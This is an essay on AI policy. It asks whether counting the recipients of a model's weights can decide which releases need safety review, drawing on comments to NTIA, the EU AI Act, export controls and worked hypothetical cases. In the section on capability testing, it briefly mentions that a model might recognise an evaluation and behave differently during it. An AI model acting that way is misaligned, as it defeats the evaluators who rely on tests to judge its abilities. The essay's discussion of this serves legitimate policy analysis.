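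GitHub (2024) objected that publishing a model doesn't make it widely available, because people still have to find it. It argued that no single metric could measure wide availability, and suggested looking at how many developers build on a model, how much people discuss and link to it, and whether popular applications use it. GitHub is right that many published models are obscure, but obscurity protects mainly against casual misuse. A criminal who wants a model that is good at hacking will search for one, and only has to find it once.

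Hugging Face (2024) distinguished the breadth of access from its scale. For example, an independent organisation could give the weights to a varied group of researchers without giving them to many people. Hugging Face's answer to question 1(c) contained no number.

Other groups disliked drawing such lines at all. SIIA, a trade association of software and information companies, asked in its *Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment* (2024) for an assessment of each model's risks and benefits, with openness as one factor. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) called the lines unnecessary. Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, saw openness as a broad spectrum that also includes data, code and documentation. They compared publishing only the weights to giving away a finished program without its source code. Stanford HAI's *Response NTIA RFC Open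 Foundation Models* (2024) urged NTIA to consider marginal risk.

Many of these commenters publish open models, host them or campaign for them, so they had reasons to oppose any threshold that might lead to regulation. But commenters who wanted restrictions did not ask for a number either. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended keeping the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available, so its test is how dangerous the model is. MIRI skipped question 1(c) and proposed a test based on what the model could help someone do.

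Support for a recipient threshold is hard to find. Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises 31 responses from companies and nonprofits, and none of the summaries mentions one. The closest is the Future Society's request for thresholds based on evaluation results. The summaries are a few sentences each, and NTIA received more than 300 comments, so someone may have proposed a recipient threshold, but the idea did not catch on.

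### What NTIA decided

NTIA's July 2024 report did not adopt a numerical threshold. It defined an open foundation model as a dual-use foundation model whose developer has released the weights "openly to the public", by download or other means.

NTIA also concluded that the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act, possibly by restricting access to some models. Officials would track how long open models take to match closed ones and develop "risk portfolios, indicators, and thresholds". NTIA was therefore willing to use thresholds, but wanted them to be based on risk.

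The definition is clear about public releases, but it leaves out large private ones. A developer could send the weights to 50,000 selected companies without releasing them to the public. NTIA was studying open models, so this limit was reasonable for its report, but a law that copied the definition would need another rule for private releases. The question became less urgent in the United States when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025.

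### The EU's 10,000 business users

The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10,000, but not for the number of people who hold a model's weights. Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties to test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model qualifies mainly by having unusually strong capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations.

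The European Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark performance and number of registered end users. The list also includes whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the Act presumes once the model is available to "at least 10 000 registered business users" established in the EU. Reaching that number doesn't automatically give a model systemic risk, because the Commission still has to weigh the other items.

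The threshold of 10,000 businesses makes sense as a measure of dependence. If 10,000 businesses each use a model for 1,000 decisions a day, a faulty update that makes it get one decision in 1,000 wrong would cause 10,000 mistakes a day, without any malicious intent. With 100 businesses, it would cause 100. The EU uses the same figure in the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, as part of its test for whether an online platform is an important gateway between businesses and their customers.

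The number of business users is a poor measure of misuse because it can include many customers of hosted models and leave out people who download an open-weight model without registering with the developer. An open-weight model with a million anonymous holders could have fewer registered business users than a hosted model used by 10,000 accountancy firms.

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter lists sources of risk for them to consider, including how they release and distribute a model, how many business users and end users it has, how easily someone could remove its safeguards, and how many malicious actors might misuse it, with what abilities and motives. The code gives no number of users at which a model becomes dangerous. It exempts a model from its security commitment if the public can already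 download a more capable one. This exemption is a version of the marginal risk test.

### Export rules for published weights

US export law generally doesn't cover technology or software that someone has "published", meaning made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on a public website is enough, no matter how many people download it.

In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The rule did not cover published weights. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send a model to one foreign company, but not to post the same model online for everyone. In May 2025, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The general exemption for published technology is older than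 the rule and did not depend on it.

This looks counterproductive if the aim is to limit the number of holders, but a licence can't control where a file goes once anyone can copy it. Castro cites the encryption program PGP, which Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. The US government investigated Zimmermann for breaking export controls but eventually dropped the case. Castro argues that the controls did nothing to keep encryption from criminals and mainly hurt American users and companies.

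The comparison with encryption software supports exempting weights that are already public, but it is a weaker argument against controlling the first release of new weights. A few programmers could write another encryption program, whereas training a leading AI model takes a great deal of money and computing power. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) adds that published weights can undermine US controls on the export of AI chips, because a Chinese laboratory that lacked the chips to train a powerful model could download one instead. Withers suggests that the United States might encourage the release of models close to or slightly ahead of China's and discourage the release of its most advanced ones, which would create a capability threshold that rises as China's models improve.

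Withers was writing when American companies had a clear lead. By late 2026 many of the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, so China's export rules mattered more. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign customers' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

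If the final rules keep this form, a Chinese developer might need permission before first publishing a restricted model, which is the last point at which a control can work. Nobody would need permission to pass on a model that was already public.

### Testing a threshold on four cases

Suppose a law required a safety review for any model whose weights go to 10,000 or more recipients. Consider four releases:

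- A developer sends a model that is very good at hacking to 500 organisations without checking them, and one is a criminal group.
- A developer sends a similar model to 9,999 organisations and lets them pass on copies.
- People download a weak model two million times from a public website.
- A developer supplies a powerful model to 20,000 vetted hospitals, on hardware designed to keep anyone from copying the weights.

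The law would not cover the 500 organisations, although the criminals already have what they need. It would also not cover the 9,999, who are one short of the threshold. If each of them had a 0.1% chance per year of posting the weights publicly, a public copy would have an even chance of appearing within about 25 days. The real chance would probably be higher, because the developer has told them they may share the weights.

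The weak model would need a review, although it may give attackers nothing they don't already have. That depends on what the model is weak at. A model that is useless for biology or hacking might still be good enough to make sexual deepfakes, and then the number of people using it would matter a great deal.

The hospitals would need a review too. If the hardware works, none of them effectively holds the weights, but the risk that somebody breaks the protection still depends on the number of hospitals. If each hospital has a one-in-a-million chance per year of losing an unprotected copy, the chance that at least one loses a copy in a given year is about 2%. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance, it is 86%. A reviewer would want to know both how many machines there are and how hard they are to break into.

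No threshold can require review of the release to 500 organisations and the one to 9,999 recipients while exempting the hospitals and the weak model, because the more dangerous releases have fewer recipients. A threshold of 20,001 would exempt the hospitals, but also the two more dangerous releases. A threshold of 500 would require review of all four.

These cases were chosen to be hard to classify, and real releases may be easier. Developers usually either keep a strong model's weights within a small group or publish them for everyone. If few releases fall in between, a threshold of 10,000 will mostly classify models the same way as asking whether the public can download them. The threshold would then add little, and applying it would require counting the people who hold the weights.

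### What a rule could measure instead

A government could set a threshold based on what a model can do. The simplest version counts the calculations used to train the model, as Biden's order did with a threshold of 10^26 and the AI Act does with 10^25. Developers know this figure before release, and it is much harder to dispute than a download count. But it measures danger only indirectly. Garcia and colleagues warned that smaller models were beginning to rival the largest ones, so a fixed limit would miss more capable models over time. Castro saw no evidence that crossing a computing threshold creates new kinds of risk.

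Testing the model is more direct. MIRI proposed that an evaluator try to get the model's help with dangerous tasks, using every feasible way of improving it after training. If the model gave no meaningful help, and the evaluator had good reason to think the test had drawn out its full abilities, a developer might safely release the weights. The second condition is hard to meet because outsiders may later find a better way to prompt or fine-tune the model, and a model that recognises a test might behave differently during it. Withers adds that a state with private data on cyberattacks could train a published model to do things that no public evaluator had the data to test.

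A capability threshold would apply to the 500 organisations and the 9,999, but not to the weak model. It would also apply to the hospitals, because it does not depend on how well the developer protects the weights.

In theory, a threshold on expected harm would include everything that matters. It would combine the chance that someone misuses the model with the damage that person would add beyond what other tools allow. Suppose the criminal group among the 500 would do $10 million of extra damage, and a public copy of any of the powerful models would lead to $50 million. Suppose also that 200 people would misuse the weak model, each adding $1,000 of damage, and that the hospitals have a 2% chance per year of losing a copy that then becomes public.

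| Release | Recipients | Expected extra harm in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, public download | Up to 2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Vetted hospitals, locked hardware | 20,000 | $1 million |
| Recipients free to pass on copies | 9,999 | About $50 million |
| Unvetted group including criminals | 500 | At least $10 million |

The two releases with the most recipients have the lowest expected harm. But these figures are invented, and a regulator's estimates would be little better. Estimates of the malicious share alone could be wrong by a factor of 100. If misusers of the weak model did 100 times as much damage, its expected harm would go from the lowest of the four to more than that from the criminals among the 500. A developer and a regulator could argue for years about such estimates, so expected harm works better as a guide for writing rules than as a legal limit.

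The last option is to regulate the conditions of access. The law could require a developer to check recipients, forbid them to pass on the weights, set security standards and limit how many people can copy the files, as RAND advises. An inspector can check most of this by reading contracts and visiting a sample of recipients. The 500 and the 9,999 would fail at once, while the hospitals would pass if independent tests showed that the locks worked. The weak model would also fail because anyone can download it, so applying the rule to every model would ban nearly all open-weight releases.

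A rule would work better if it considered both capability and access. The government could first ask whether a model gives dangerous help that people can't already get, and impose conditions on access only if it does. The weak model would then need no vetting, the hospitals could use the powerful one, and the other two developers would have to change their plans. But a model capable enough to face the conditions could never meet them as an open-weight release, so the capability threshold would determine which models could be released openly. People who value open models would have good reason to contest where the government set it.

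### What a count can still do

The best argument for a recipient threshold is that everyone can understand it. A company that plans to send a model to 200 customers knows that it will exceed a limit of 100, and doesn't have to guess what an official will think of its safety tests. If the company keeps a list of recipients, an inspector can check the number in an afternoon.

This works only for releases that the developer controls. For an open-weight model, a regulator would have to rely on download counts, and a rival could push a model over a threshold of 10,000 downloads with a simple script. A developer who wanted to stay below the threshold could publish by torrent, where there may be no central count. Even with a reliable list, a developer could avoid a limit on organisations by giving the weights to one large consortium and letting its members share them.

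A threshold based on the number of users also tends to take effect too late. A model that gains 100,000 downloads a day passes 10,000 in less than two and a half hours, and a review that starts then can't get the copies back. Timing is less of a problem for the EU's threshold, because the provider of a hosted model can still change or withdraw it after the 10,000th business signs up. For weights, the law would have to apply to the number of recipients the developer plans to have, and there is no such number to review if the developer plans to let anyone download the model.

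A threshold on the number of people who hold a model's weights is more useful as a trigger for review than as the sole test of whether a release is safe, because the number does not measure what recipients intend to do. For example, a developer with 50 vetted partners might have to tell the regulator before adding the 51st, and show that its checks and security can cope with a larger group. The regulator would not have to believe that 50 partners are safe and 51 are dangerous, because the threshold would only determine when a review is required.

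The starting number would still be partly a guess, because the limit that gives a 1% chance of a malicious holder could be 100 or 10,000 holders, depending on how common malicious holders are. A regulator could start near 100 and raise the limit as partners pass inspections. Starting at 10,000 would be harder to correct, because lowering the limit later would not remove copies people already had.
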